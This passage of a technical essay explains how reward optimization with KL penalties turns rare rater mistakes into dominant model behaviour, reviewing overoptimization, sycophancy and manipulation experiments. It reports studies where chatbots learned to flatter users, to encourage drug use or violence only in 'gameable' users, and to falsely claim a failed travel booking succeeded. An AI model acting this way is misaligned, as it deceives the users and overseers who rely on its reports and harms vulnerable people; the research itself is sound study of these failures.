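Stopping training early also limits how far rare mistakes can grow, in the same way as a larger β. In one idealized algorithm without a penalty, each step multiplies the probability of every answer y by exp(ηr(y)), where η is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. After T steps, the policy is exactly π* for β = 1/(ηT). A policy trained with a low β may therefore not have moved as far as the formula predicts.

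Exploration sets another limit, because the algorithm learns directly only from answers the model samples. OpenAI's original recipe used about 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. If the model generated ten answers to each, a kind of answer with a probability of one in a million would have only a 27% chance of appearing at least once. The formula might predict that this kind of answer takes over, but it may never appear in training. An overrated kind of answer that makes up 1% of the output would appear about 3,100 times.

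This protection can wear off during training. In best-of-n, every draw comes from the same base policy, so a rare answer is equally rare on each draw. But in reinforcement learning, the model samples from the updated policy. Once it finds a high-scoring answer, it gives that answer more often, so training has more chances to reinforce it. Because a model uses the same parameters for all its answers, rewarding one confident invented citation can also make others more likely, including ones it has never sampled.

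Better training doesn't solve the problem, because π* is the right answer to the wrong question. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

β ln Z − J(π) = β KL(π‖π*),

so the penalized score J measures how close a policy is to the optimum. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) recommends it for this reason as a way to compare training methods. Suppose two training runs use β = 0.2 in the running example, and one of them never discovers the overrated answers. The best policy it can find is more than 99.9% sound and has a penalized score of 0.98. The other run reaches the true optimum, with 62% invented rulings and a penalized score of 1.17. Developers who compared the two runs by the objective they had set would choose the second.

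## Mode-seeking: when a rare mistake is dropped and when it takes over

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty fits a policy to the tilted target π* by minimizing reverse KL. A policy that can match π* gives every kind of answer the share that the formula predicts. If the policy can't match π*, the direction of the KL divergence affects which answers it leaves out. Researchers often call reverse KL mode-seeking because a limited policy fitted this way tends to concentrate on one mode, or peak, of the target. A rare mistake disappears if it is a minor peak, but it can become the policy's only answer if high scores have made it the main peak.

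### Fitting one peak to two

Suppose a driver passes an obstacle on the left and on the right equally often. With the obstacle at position 0, the driver's positions form two equal normal peaks centered at −4 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. A limited policy can produce only one normal distribution, but training sets its center and width.

The best fit by forward KL has the same mean and variance as the target, so it is centered on the obstacle with a standard deviation of about 4.1. The best fit by reverse KL is close to one of the two peaks.

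| Policy | KL(target‖policy) | KL(policy‖target) |
|---|---|---|
| Broad, centered on the obstacle | 0.72 | 2.10 |
| One peak only | 15.3 | 0.69 |

Forward KL averages ln(target/policy) over what the driver does. The one-peak policy gives almost no probability to half of those cases, so its forward KL is large. Reverse KL averages ln(policy/target) over what the policy does. The one-peak policy stays on one side, where it gives each action twice the probability the driver does, so its reverse KL is only ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

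The broad policy covers both sides, but 37% of its positions are within 2 units of the obstacle, compared with about 2% of the driver's. A limited policy fitted by forward KL can therefore make mistakes that the demonstrator almost never makes, while one fitted by reverse KL loses variety.

When the peaks are far apart, keeping only a peak with share w gives a reverse KL of ln(1/w), so the best single peak to keep is the one with the largest share. Dropping a peak that holds 1% of the target raises the reverse KL by only about 0.01.

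Forward KL becomes infinite if the policy drops that peak completely, but it rises slowly along the way. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) gives a lower bound for any group of answers that has probability a under the demonstrators and b under the policy:

KL(demonstrators‖policy) ≥ a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)].

If demonstrators make a mistake 1% of the time, the bound is only 0.08 even when the policy makes it once in a million answers. So forward KL strongly discourages a policy from dropping common behavior, but only weakly discourages it from greatly reducing the rate of a rare mistake.

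### Which peak wins

In the running example, 90% of the demonstrators' answers are sound, 9% are plainly bad and 1% are overrated. If each kind is treated as a single answer and the policy can give only one of the three, the reverse KL with human behavior as the target is 0.11 for the sound answer, 2.41 for the plainly bad one and 4.61 for the overrated one. Minimizing reverse KL therefore selects the sound answer, and the error rate falls from the demonstrators' 10% to zero. Sampling a clone near temperature zero has the same effect.

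Scoring makes high-scoring answers more common in the target π*, and the effect grows as β falls. When β falls to 1/ln 90 ≈ 0.22, overrated answers become as common as sound ones, so the one-answer policy switches from sound answers to overrated ones.

| β | Error rate if the policy matches the target | Error rate if it can give only one answer |
|---|---|---|
| No scores | 10% | 0% |
| 1 | 6.3% | 0% |
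| 0.5 | 8.7% | 0% |
| 0.23 | 46% | 0% |
| 0.22 | 51% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 100% |

When β falls from 0.23 to 0.22, the one-answer policy goes from always right to always wrong. The target is already getting worse as β falls toward 0.23, but the policy's error rate doesn't show this.

The switch depends on the trade-off between score and KL penalty. Always giving the sound answer scores 1 with a penalty of 0.105β, while always giving the overrated answer scores 2 with a penalty of 4.605β. The overrated answer therefore scores 1 point more, but its penalty is 4.5β larger. That extra penalty outweighs the extra point at β = 0.5, where it is 2.25, but not at β = 0.2, where it is 0.9.

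For any two answers, the tilted target gives both the same probability when

β = (score gap) / ln(ratio of their base probabilities).

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen and colleagues) tests this prediction in a simulation with 100 possible answers. One group of good answers scored 0.75, and a rarer group scored 1. Their base log-probabilities were about −4.05 and −5.95, so the formula predicts that the policy's preference switches at β = 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.132. The trained policy did prefer the common group at β = 0.15 and the rare one at β = 0.10.

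A similar threshold exists when answers vary continuously. *When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?* (2026) works out the tilted target for a base policy made of normal peaks and a score that falls with the squared distance from a favored point. Suppose 99% of the base policy lies around −4 and 1% around 4, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the score is −(y − 4)². Tilting multiplies the size of the main peak, relative to the rare one, by

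exp[−32/(1 + β/2)].

The two peaks are equal at β ≈ 12. This is much higher than 0.22 because the centers of the peaks differ by 64 points in score. The simple formula gives 64/ln 99 ≈ 13.9, but some answers in the main peak lie closer to the favored point than the peak's center does, so the switch happens at a lower β.

A rare mistake can still be the most probable exact text, which is easy to miss when each kind of answer is treated as a single answer. Suppose the sound 90% consists of 1,000 different wordings, each with a probability of 0.09%, while the invented court ruling always appears in the same words and has a probability of 1%. A policy that could give only one exact text would choose the ruling, even if the target were human behavior and no rater scores were involved. Whether a mistake is a minor peak therefore depends on how varied the sound answers are and how much of that variety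 the policy can reproduce.

### A robot that imitates by failing

A limited policy can also copy a rare mistake because the mistake is the only part of the demonstrator's behavior that it can reproduce. In *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital, Christiano describes a person who stacks blocks successfully in 95% of trials, taking about 3 seconds, and knocks the pile over in the other 5%. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over almost exactly as the person does.

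If the robot always fails, then

KL(robot‖person) = ln(1/0.05) ≈ 3.0 nats,

where a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural ones. If the robot ever stacks the blocks slowly, the divergence is infinite, because the person never does that. Reverse KL therefore selects a robot that fails every time. Christiano notes that two other natural definitions of good imitation favor the same robot. It is the hardest to tell apart from the person, and it is the most likely to do what the person does on a given trial.

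Forward KL doesn't help. The person usually stacks the blocks quickly and the robot never does, so KL(person‖robot) is infinite whatever else the robot does. *MaD-RL* (2026) describes a common remedy for infinite reverse KL, which is to smooth the target so that no outcome has zero probability. A small nonzero probability can still leave the robot failing almost every time. If the person stacks the blocks slowly once in 1,000 trials, the best robot by reverse KL keeps the person's ratio of slow successes to failures, 1 to 50, and fails 98% of the time. Forward KL gives the same ratio if the robot has a tiny fixed chance of stacking quickly, which keeps the divergence finite.

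Both directions treat a slow success as a different outcome from a fast one, even though it is nearly as good. Christiano concludes that developers can't count on an imitator to do only what its user would do, and shouldn't want such a guarantee, since the best behavior here is something the person never does. A rater who watched the robot would give slow stacking a high score, and Christiano considers falling back on maximization a sensible response. He still wanted to repair direct imitation, because maximization has problems too.

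Language models can face a similar problem when demonstrators have information that the model lacks. The model can copy a lawyer's confident way of citing cases without having the information needed to cite them correctly. Answering "I don't know" would be better, but a lawyer who knew the cases would rarely have written that.

### When the policy can match its target

All these cases depend on a policy that can't match its target. When a policy can match its target, neither forward nor reverse KL divergence favors dropping a peak. GX-Chen and colleagues demonstrate this with a two-peaked target. A policy restricted to one normal distribution covers both peaks under forward KL but only one under reverse KL. A policy with a separate adjustable probability for each option reproduces both peaks under either.

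They place large language models in the flexible group and conclude that when such a model concentrates on a few answers, it does so mainly because the target is concentrated, as it is at the low values of β that developers commonly use. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) gives the same explanation for image generators.

The scores cause the takeover, and mode-seeking makes it sudden. In the running example at β = 0.1, a policy that matches the target is already wrong 99.6% of the time, and limiting it to one answer adds only 0.4 percentage points to its error rate.

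### Forward-KL penalties

If reverse KL were the main cause, replacing the penalty KL(π‖π₀) with KL(π₀‖π) might seem to solve the problem. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this changes the target as well. The optimal policy becomes

π(y) = βπ₀(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a number above the highest score, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. A lower β brings Λ closer to the highest score, which makes the denominator for the top-scoring answers very small. In the running example, the two penalties produce these shares of overrated answers:

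| β | Reverse-KL penalty | Forward-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 7.5% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 62% | 81% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 91% |

The forward-KL penalty preserves more sound answers when β is very low, but at moderate values it lets the probability of overrated answers grow much faster. The same β may not represent the same optimization strength for both penalties, so comparing policies with the same average score is fairer. With a forward-KL penalty and β = 1, the average score is 1.08 and the error rate is 17%. A reverse-KL penalty gives the same average score at β ≈ 0.455, with an error rate of 10%.

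A forward-KL penalty also gives less protection against new kinds of mistake. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) compares a normal base policy with a policy that puts 5% of its answers in a new peak six standard deviations away. When the rest of the policy had also shifted slightly, adding this peak raised the forward KL from 0.043 to 0.094 and the reverse KL from 0.043 to 0.745. Moving the peak further away increased the reverse KL but hardly changed the forward KL, which averages only over the base policy's answers. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the optimum under a forward-KL penalty can include answers that the base policy never gives, if they score higher than all the answers it does give.

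They also show that training with a forward-KL penalty differs from fitting a policy to a fixed target by forward KL. To fit the policy to the target, developers would have to draw answers from the target and train the policy to imitate them. Some methods approximate this by imitating only high-scoring samples.

### The dispute over lost diversity

Several recent papers nevertheless blame reverse KL itself. Most study reasoning models, which a program rewards with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Researchers measure these models by pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of k attempts. Reinforcement learning often raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k for large k, sometimes below the base model's level. Here the model loses rare correct solutions rather than rare mistakes, but the same mathematics applies.

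In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss to mode-seeking. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Their method has a setting, α, that moves the fit from forward KL at 0 to reverse KL at 1. High values of α gave the best pass@1, and low values gave the best pass@256.

These results show that the choice of divergence matters in practice. But the same paper proves that, as β approaches zero, the penalized target becomes the base policy with its wrong answers removed and the relative probabilities of the correct ones unchanged. A policy that matched this target would keep every correct solution the base policy had. Reverse KL can therefore explain the loss of correct solutions only if the model can't match the target or training doesn't reach it.

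Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, also blame reverse KL, but their derivation supports GX-Chen's explanation. They leave out both the KL penalty and any bonus for variety, and find that the target then shrinks to the single highest-scoring answer, so a policy that covered it perfectly would have no diversity. As a remedy, they build a broader target from each group of sampled answers and train the policy to reduce its squared difference from that target. On a set of optimization puzzles, this raised solution quality from 40.1% to 43.9%. The gain doesn't show that forward KL was responsible, because the remedy also changed the target, and a squared difference has no forward or reverse direction.

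*TMPO* (2026), a paper on image generators, goes further and wrongly claims that under reverse KL a policy can collapse to one mode without penalty. An answer the policy never gives adds nothing to the sum, but its probability has to go to other answers, which raises the divergence. Collapsing two equal peaks into one raises it by 0.69. *TMPO* also guarantees that if the forward KL is at most δ, no answer's probability differs from the target's by more than √(δ/2). This follows from Pinsker's inequality, so the same guarantee holds for reverse KL.

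Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report stronger practical evidence in *The Choice of Divergence*. They replaced the usual penalty with forward KL or a related divergence, so that the model kept rehearsing what the base model could do. In tests on mathematics and database queries, with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, they report better pass@1 and pass@k than GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Rehearsal may help by changing the target, which would also fit GX-Chen's account. GX-Chen and colleagues also point out that some versions of GRPO may estimate forward KL by accident. *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture for Lambert's textbook, notes that developers of reasoning models often dropped the KL penalty, which leaves nothing in the objective to favor variety among correct answers.

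### Where both explanations hold

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows how a diverse target can still produce a collapsed policy. In its example, sequences are three tokens long, and each token is 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, so 9 of the 27 possible sequences are correct, and the base policy produces a correct one about 35% of the time. The trained policy's choice of third token depends only on the second token, not the first, so it can't match the target.

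The policy can still be correct by repeating one token. At β = 0.2, it gave (0,0,0), (1,1,1) or (2,2,2) 97% of the time, and at β = 0.1 it gave (0,0,0) 97% of the time. The target gives about 49% of its probability to the other six correct sequences, which the policy rarely produced. The policy with the lowest forward KL preserved more variety but was correct only about 39% of the time.

Reverse KL is therefore the better choice here if only accuracy matters and the checker is reliable. But if the checker wrongly accepted (0,0,0), nearly every answer at β = 0.1 would be wrong. A policy that matched the target would give that answer at most about half the time, because the three repeated sequences together make up only 51% of the target. A limited policy can turn a mistake into its main answer because the mistake is easy to produce, even if it scores no higher than correct answers.

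GX-Chen's argument applies to the best possible flexible policy, while Dymetman's applies to a limited one. Researchers haven't settled which is closer to real language models. Real models are far more flexible than a policy that sees only the previous token, but Dymetman cites proofs that, for some base models and simple checkers, no model that writes one token at a time can match the filtered target.

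### Collapse during training

A flexible policy can also collapse before it reaches its target. Dymetman let the policy see both earlier tokens, so it could match the target exactly, but training from the base policy still collapsed at low β. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the problem.

An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to pick 1 or 2 at random and gave the same reward for either number. Across several values of β, all but one of the runs with the standard method ended up giving only one number. Most, but not all, settled on 1, which the base model preferred. The target can't explain a run that settled on 2, because equal rewards preserve the base model's preference for 1.

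*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) offers an explanation based on how the policy learns. In a simple model without a KL penalty, each answer's update equals its current probability times its advantage (its score minus the policy's average score). Common answers therefore receive larger updates than rare ones with the same score.

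For example, suppose a policy gives one correct answer 30% of the time, a second correct answer 20% of the time, and wrong answers the other 50%. By the time training has reduced wrong answers to 1%, the split between the two correct answers has moved from 60:40 to about 83:17. The drift slows as wrong answers disappear, because the advantage of a correct answer approaches zero.

In exact training, a KL penalty changes this result because it pulls the policy back toward the base policy's ratios. Sinha, Elango and Liu claim that the penalty doesn't change the result. In practice, as *Beyond the Dirac Delta* explains, the penalty acts only on samples that the policy generates. Once an answer has stopped appearing, there may be no signal to bring it back.

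At first, the same process protects against the rare mistake in the running example. Sound answers have an advantage of only 0.08, but they make up 90% of the output, so they receive an update of 0.072. Overrated answers have an advantage of 1.08 but are so rare that their update is only 0.011. Sound answers therefore gain on overrated ones until plainly bad answers are only about twice as common as overrated ones, and a developer who stopped training during this period would see only the improvement. After that, overrated answers start to catch up, and without a penalty they eventually take over.

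Methods that restore diversity can remove this protection. GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the scores so that all answers above a chosen threshold become equally likely. If the threshold were 1 and there were only one answer of each kind, the invented ruling would rise from 1% to about half of the output. Sinha, Elango and Liu divide each answer's score by its current probability, so that answers become common in proportion to their scores. With scores of 0, 1 and 2, the ruling would make up two-thirds of the output.

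## Experiments on what optimizing human feedback does to errors

To measure how optimization changes errors, an experiment needs a way to catch the mistakes raters miss, and more raters of the same kind would miss them too. Most researchers have therefore either replaced human raters with a model whose scores they treat as the truth or used tasks with known answers. The two methods can be compared directly only if optimization starts from a policy trained by imitation.

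### A large reward model in place of people

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) established the usual design for these experiments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer with the higher gold score, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90% of these labels. Then they optimized a policy for a proxy's score and measured how the gold score changed.

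The policy had learned from human demonstrations, so the experiment compares optimization with imitation. Let R be the gain in average gold score over this starting policy, and let d be the square root of the KL divergence from it. The results fit two curves:

best-of-n: R = d(a − bd),

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d),

where a and b are fitted constants that can differ between the two methods.

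Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(a/b). Optimization therefore becomes worse than imitation once the KL divergence passes 4 times its value at the peak for best-of-n, or e² ≈ 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. If the best-of-n score peaked at n = 16, it would fall back to the imitator's score only at n ≈ 4,200. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from results up to n = 1,000, then found that it held up to n = 60,000.

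Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n did for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal proxy scores instead of equal KL divergence, the results were more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so its effect on the gold score was the same as stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

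Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the gold score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better. Their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The labels always matched the gold model's preferences, so the only errors in this experiment were those the proxy added. If the gold model had given an invented court ruling its highest score, the experiment would have counted more invented rulings as an improvement. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is that the design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. The gold score is also an average, so a decline could mean that many answers got slightly worse or that a few got much worse.

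### More comparisons and other methods

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how the results depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers, trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. The highest gold score that best-of-n reached grew roughly in proportion to √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons.

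The formula comes from a simplified model in which the true values of answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If every answer in the comparisons is a possible response to the prompt, no policy can gain more than

σ √(2 ln(1 + 2M)).

This limit is about 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and about 5.2σ with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by only 37%. A separate limit, σ√(2K), applies to any policy whose KL divergence from the base policy is at most K. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should increase K only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If they increase it faster, they risk overoptimizing.

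The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, but it hardly distinguishes √(ln M) from ln M. For the smallest proxy, the two fitted about equally well. The pattern also held when Aouad and colleagues drew the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them. Such noise mainly affects close pairs and doesn't favor any kind of answer. They used no human raters and started from a chatbot that had already been post-trained. They also reweighted sampled answers by the formula for the penalized optimum instead of training a policy.

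Quality also rises and then falls in methods that have no separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a policy's answers to those in the dataset. Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length during training did not prevent the decline.

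### Human comparisons and an imitation baseline

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, tested optimization with real human ratings. They trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 demonstrations, then had 16 crowdworkers compare pairs of its answers to another 10,000 instructions. They optimized the model in several ways and asked crowdworkers whether they preferred its answers to those of an OpenAI model, Davinci003. They also tried training on simulated ratings:

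| Method | Source of comparisons | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | None | 44% |
| Best-of-n | People | 51% |
| Reinforcement learning | People | 55% |
| Reinforcement learning | One GPT-4 annotator | 50% |
| Reinforcement learning | Thirteen simulated annotators, 25% of labels flipped | 43% |

Davinci003 had also written the demonstrations, so a perfect copy of the demonstrator should win about half the time. The clone won slightly less often than that, and the model trained with reinforcement learning on human comparisons won more often. This supports the claim that optimizing for ratings can produce a model that people prefer to its demonstrator. But with the noisiest ratings, reinforcement learning did no better than imitation.

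These win rates don't measure how often the answers were wrong. The people who judged the final answers probably had much the same habits as those who supplied the training comparisons, who preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and an answer with a list 69% of the time. The average answer grew from 278 characters after imitation to 570 with best-of-16. The crowdworkers gave the small model trained by reinforcement learning a higher win rate than ChatGPT, but Dubois and colleagues doubt that it was better and point out that they had told ChatGPT to keep its answers short. If the small model had learned to make confident mistakes that crowdworkers overlook, this test would have counted answers containing them as wins.

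The experiment could still reveal errors that the reward model added. As the researchers optimized more strongly for the reward model's scores, which were learned from human comparisons, the human win rate rose and then fell. The KL penalty did not prevent the decline, and with reinforcement learning the win rate usually peaked very early in training.

In another experiment with human data, described by Lambert, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split a set of human comparisons in half and trained one reward model on each half. They then optimized a policy for the first model's score and checked it with the second. Here too the scores diverged after about 150,000 training samples, when improvements on the first no longer carried over to the second. This check reveals errors that differ between the halves, but it doesn't reveal errors common to both. If raters generally overrated an invented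 ruling, both reward models would too.

### Why noisy labels made best-of-n worse

To find out what caused the decline, Dubois and colleagues varied their simulated annotators. With a single, consistent GPT-4 annotator, the win rate kept rising as n increased. When they flipped 25% of the labels at random, the win rate rose and then fell. Of the flip rates they tried, 25% was the lowest that produced the decline. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, put the turning point in this experiment at 16 samples, beyond which best-of-n made the answers worse.

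The reward models learned from only about 10,000 comparisons, so random flips made their rankings less accurate. With unlimited data, the flips would not have affected best-of-n. Less accurate rankings alone don't explain the decline, because selection still helps when a score's errors are normal and independent of quality. The noise must have produced heavier-tailed errors or errors that favored certain kinds of answer. Wu's finding that random flips strengthen a reward model's bias toward long answers fits the second explanation, but Dubois and colleagues did not test which explanation was correct.

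The results for the consistent annotator do not show that consistent raters are safe, because in their main comparison Dubois and colleagues used the same GPT-4 annotator to supply the training labels and to judge the results. If the annotator overrated some kind of answer, it would have done so both times, and its bias would have looked like improvement in the model. When people judged the results, the model trained on the annotator's ratings had a win rate of 50%, compared with 55% for the model trained on human ratings.

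In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) used Gao's design with smaller open models and added 25% label noise. They also trained the policy by imitation first. Under reinforcement learning, a KL penalty stopped the gold score from declining only at a coefficient of 0.2, which significantly reduced performance. For best-of-n, they trained five reward models on the same noisy labels and used the lowest of the five scores for each answer. The gold score then did not decline up to n = 12,500. It still declined when they used the average of the five scores.

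The five reward models differed only in the random starting values of one component and in the order of the training data. Taking the lowest score removes mistakes that only some of the models make, such as chance errors, but not a preference that all five learned from the labels. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, so their experiment included no shared human misconception that could have exposed this weakness.

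### Agreement with a user's false belief

Sycophancy is easier to test because the right answer is known. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from established benchmarks and added pressure from the user, who either tentatively suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure.

In one experiment, researchers generated 64 answers to each prompt that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored all 128 with public reward models. The answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was slightly larger when the user challenged the model than when the user suggested an answer.

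Best-of-n then increased sycophancy where agreement had scored higher than correction and reduced it where correction had scored higher. This second test used answers from a different model, which had not been told to agree or disagree, so the score gap also predicted the direction of change for new answers.

The average over all prompts can hide these changes. Suppose a policy agrees with 20% of false beliefs. On the 35% of prompts where agreement scores higher, selection raises this to 50%, and on the other 65% it lowers it to 5%. The overall rate is then

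0.35 × 50% + 0.65 × 5% ≈ 21%.

The overall error rate has barely changed, but the errors now occur mainly on prompts where the reward model favors them. These rates are invented, but Shapira and colleagues observed the same two opposite trends.

They also compared a model trained by imitation with a version of it after reinforcement learning, and the later version was more sycophantic. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and it doesn't show whether the imitation-trained model agreed with users more or less often than its demonstrators would have.

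The 30 to 40% figure describes the reward models, not how often chatbots agree with mistakes, because the researchers instructed a model to write equal numbers of agreeing and correcting answers. The study also didn't trace the reward models' preferences back to the people who labeled their training data, so the preference for agreement could have come from those people or from errors the reward models added.

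### A small minority of exploitable users

A mistake can also be rare because few raters make it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what happens when a chatbot can identify those raters. They repeatedly trained a chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users.

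In one setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about urges to do things such as take drugs, steal or act violently. A small fraction of the users were designed to be "gameable", meaning that they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the harmful behavior. The other users rewarded appropriate advice. Background information in each conversation hinted at which kind of user it was, for example by describing the person as gullible and dependent on the chatbot, or as independent.

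Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot encouraged harmful behavior in those users and gave the other 98% appropriate advice. In one pair of test conversations, the same model responded very differently to two users who differed only in how their character was described. The model also targeted gameable users when the descriptions didn't call them gullible, so it could learn to identify them from other cues.

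A simple calculation shows why targeting pays. Suppose gameable users score encouragement 1 and sound advice −1, while everyone else does the reverse. The average scores are then:

| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | −0.96 |
| Give everyone sound advice | 0.96 |
| Encourage only gameable users | 1 |

Pooling the ratings would show that encouragement is a bad answer, since 98% of users reject it. But a policy that distinguishes the two groups can follow each group's ratings, including the mistaken ones. In the formula for the penalized optimum, the answer to each prompt depends only on the scores for that prompt, so the number of prompts from gameable users matters only because training needs enough examples to learn the pattern.

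Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to testing a rare rater mistake. The mistaken ratings were few and systematic, and they favored an answer that the starting model almost never gave. Optimization made harmful advice common specifically for the gameable users, who failed to penalize it. Training a model to imitate a careful therapist who saw the same cues would not have taught it to encourage these users, because the therapist would not have encouraged them.

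The overall rate of harm can stay low enough to escape notice. If 2% of users were gameable and the chatbot harmed all of them and no one else, a check of 50 random conversations would miss the problem 36% of the time. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse than the original model on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity.

In a second setting, a chatbot tried to book travel with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so training taught the chatbot to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

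The starting model in these experiments was a chatbot with safety training, not a pure imitator, so the before-and-after comparison measures how optimizing for user feedback changes a finished product. Williams and colleagues found similar harmful behavior in other models with up to 27 billion parameters.

The simulation does not show how many real users would reward such advice, how consistently they would do so, or whether ordinary conversations contain clear enough cues to identify them. Language models played the users, and the researchers designed the gameable ones to give bad feedback. Another language model judged most of the harm. Under these conditions, a small minority of gameable users can be enough for targeting to emerge, but the simulation does not measure how often it happens in deployed chatbots. Paid raters are harder to target, because a model usually has no information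 about who will rate its answer.

### Evidence from human evaluators and ChatGPT

In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested whether models trained with RLHF could mislead real people. Their evaluators had limited time to judge answers to factual questions and programming tasks. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but the answers were not correct more often.

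The running example showed the same change at β ≈ 0.455, where the error rate stayed constant but the mistakes became more convincing. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and evaluators accept 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones, or 60% overall. If training raises their acceptance of wrong answers to 50%, overall acceptance rises to 70% while accuracy stays at 50%. Developers who looked only at the acceptance rate would conclude that the model had improved.

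Wen and colleagues compared models before and after RLHF, so their experiment shows the effect of optimization but doesn't compare the resulting errors with those of a human demonstrator. Evaluators with more time might have caught more mistakes. Williams and colleagues still see the study as support for their simulations, because it found a similar effect with real people in a setting where the stakes were lower and evaluators should have been harder to exploit.

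A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. According to Shapira and colleagues, the company attributed the problem to post-training that gave too much weight to short-term preference signals. A flattering answer can please users immediately even if it serves them badly later.

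This account fits the theory and concerns a deployed product, but it is a company's diagnosis of one release, not a controlled experiment. It doesn't separate the effect of biased ratings from the effect of optimizing harder for them. Shapira and colleagues set out to separate the two.

### Using comparisons to correct demonstrations

Developers can also use human comparisons to decide which examples a model should imitate. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) compares this approach with DPO when both the demonstrations and the comparisons are unreliable.

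In most of the experiments, the researchers used a small language model in place of an unreliable person. The model wrote the demonstrations, and a classifier built from it made the comparisons. The researchers then trained a larger model on mathematics problems, database queries and everyday instructions. The mathematics problems had known answers, and the database queries could be checked by running them, so on these tasks the researchers measured real error rates instead of approval.

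As in the chess experiment, imitation alone produced a model better than its demonstrator, this time on every task. The model was still much less accurate than one trained on correct demonstrations, because it had learned some of the demonstrator's errors.

Further training with DPO added little or nothing, and sometimes reduced performance. To find the cause, the researchers replaced the unreliable comparisons on the mathematics problems with ones based on the correct answers. DPO then improved on imitation even when the demonstrations contained mistakes, so the failure came largely from the unreliable comparisons.

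Adjusting the KL penalty didn't solve the problem, and only a narrow range of penalties gave any improvement. DPO overoptimized for the unreliable comparisons when the penalty was weak, and when it was strong, the policy stayed too close to the imitator to correct the imitator's errors.

Iterative label refinement uses the same kind of comparison differently:

1. Train a model on the demonstrations.
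2. Have the model write an alternative to a demonstration.
3. Ask the rater which of the two is better, and replace the demonstration if the rater prefers the alternative.
4. Train a new model on the corrected demonstrations, then repeat the process.

Label refinement outperformed DPO in all four settings with simulated raters, although the gains were modest. In the smaller mathematics setting, accuracy stayed between about 35% and 39% for both methods throughout. Label refinement also did better than DPO in a study where people wrote demonstrations and made comparisons under time pressure.

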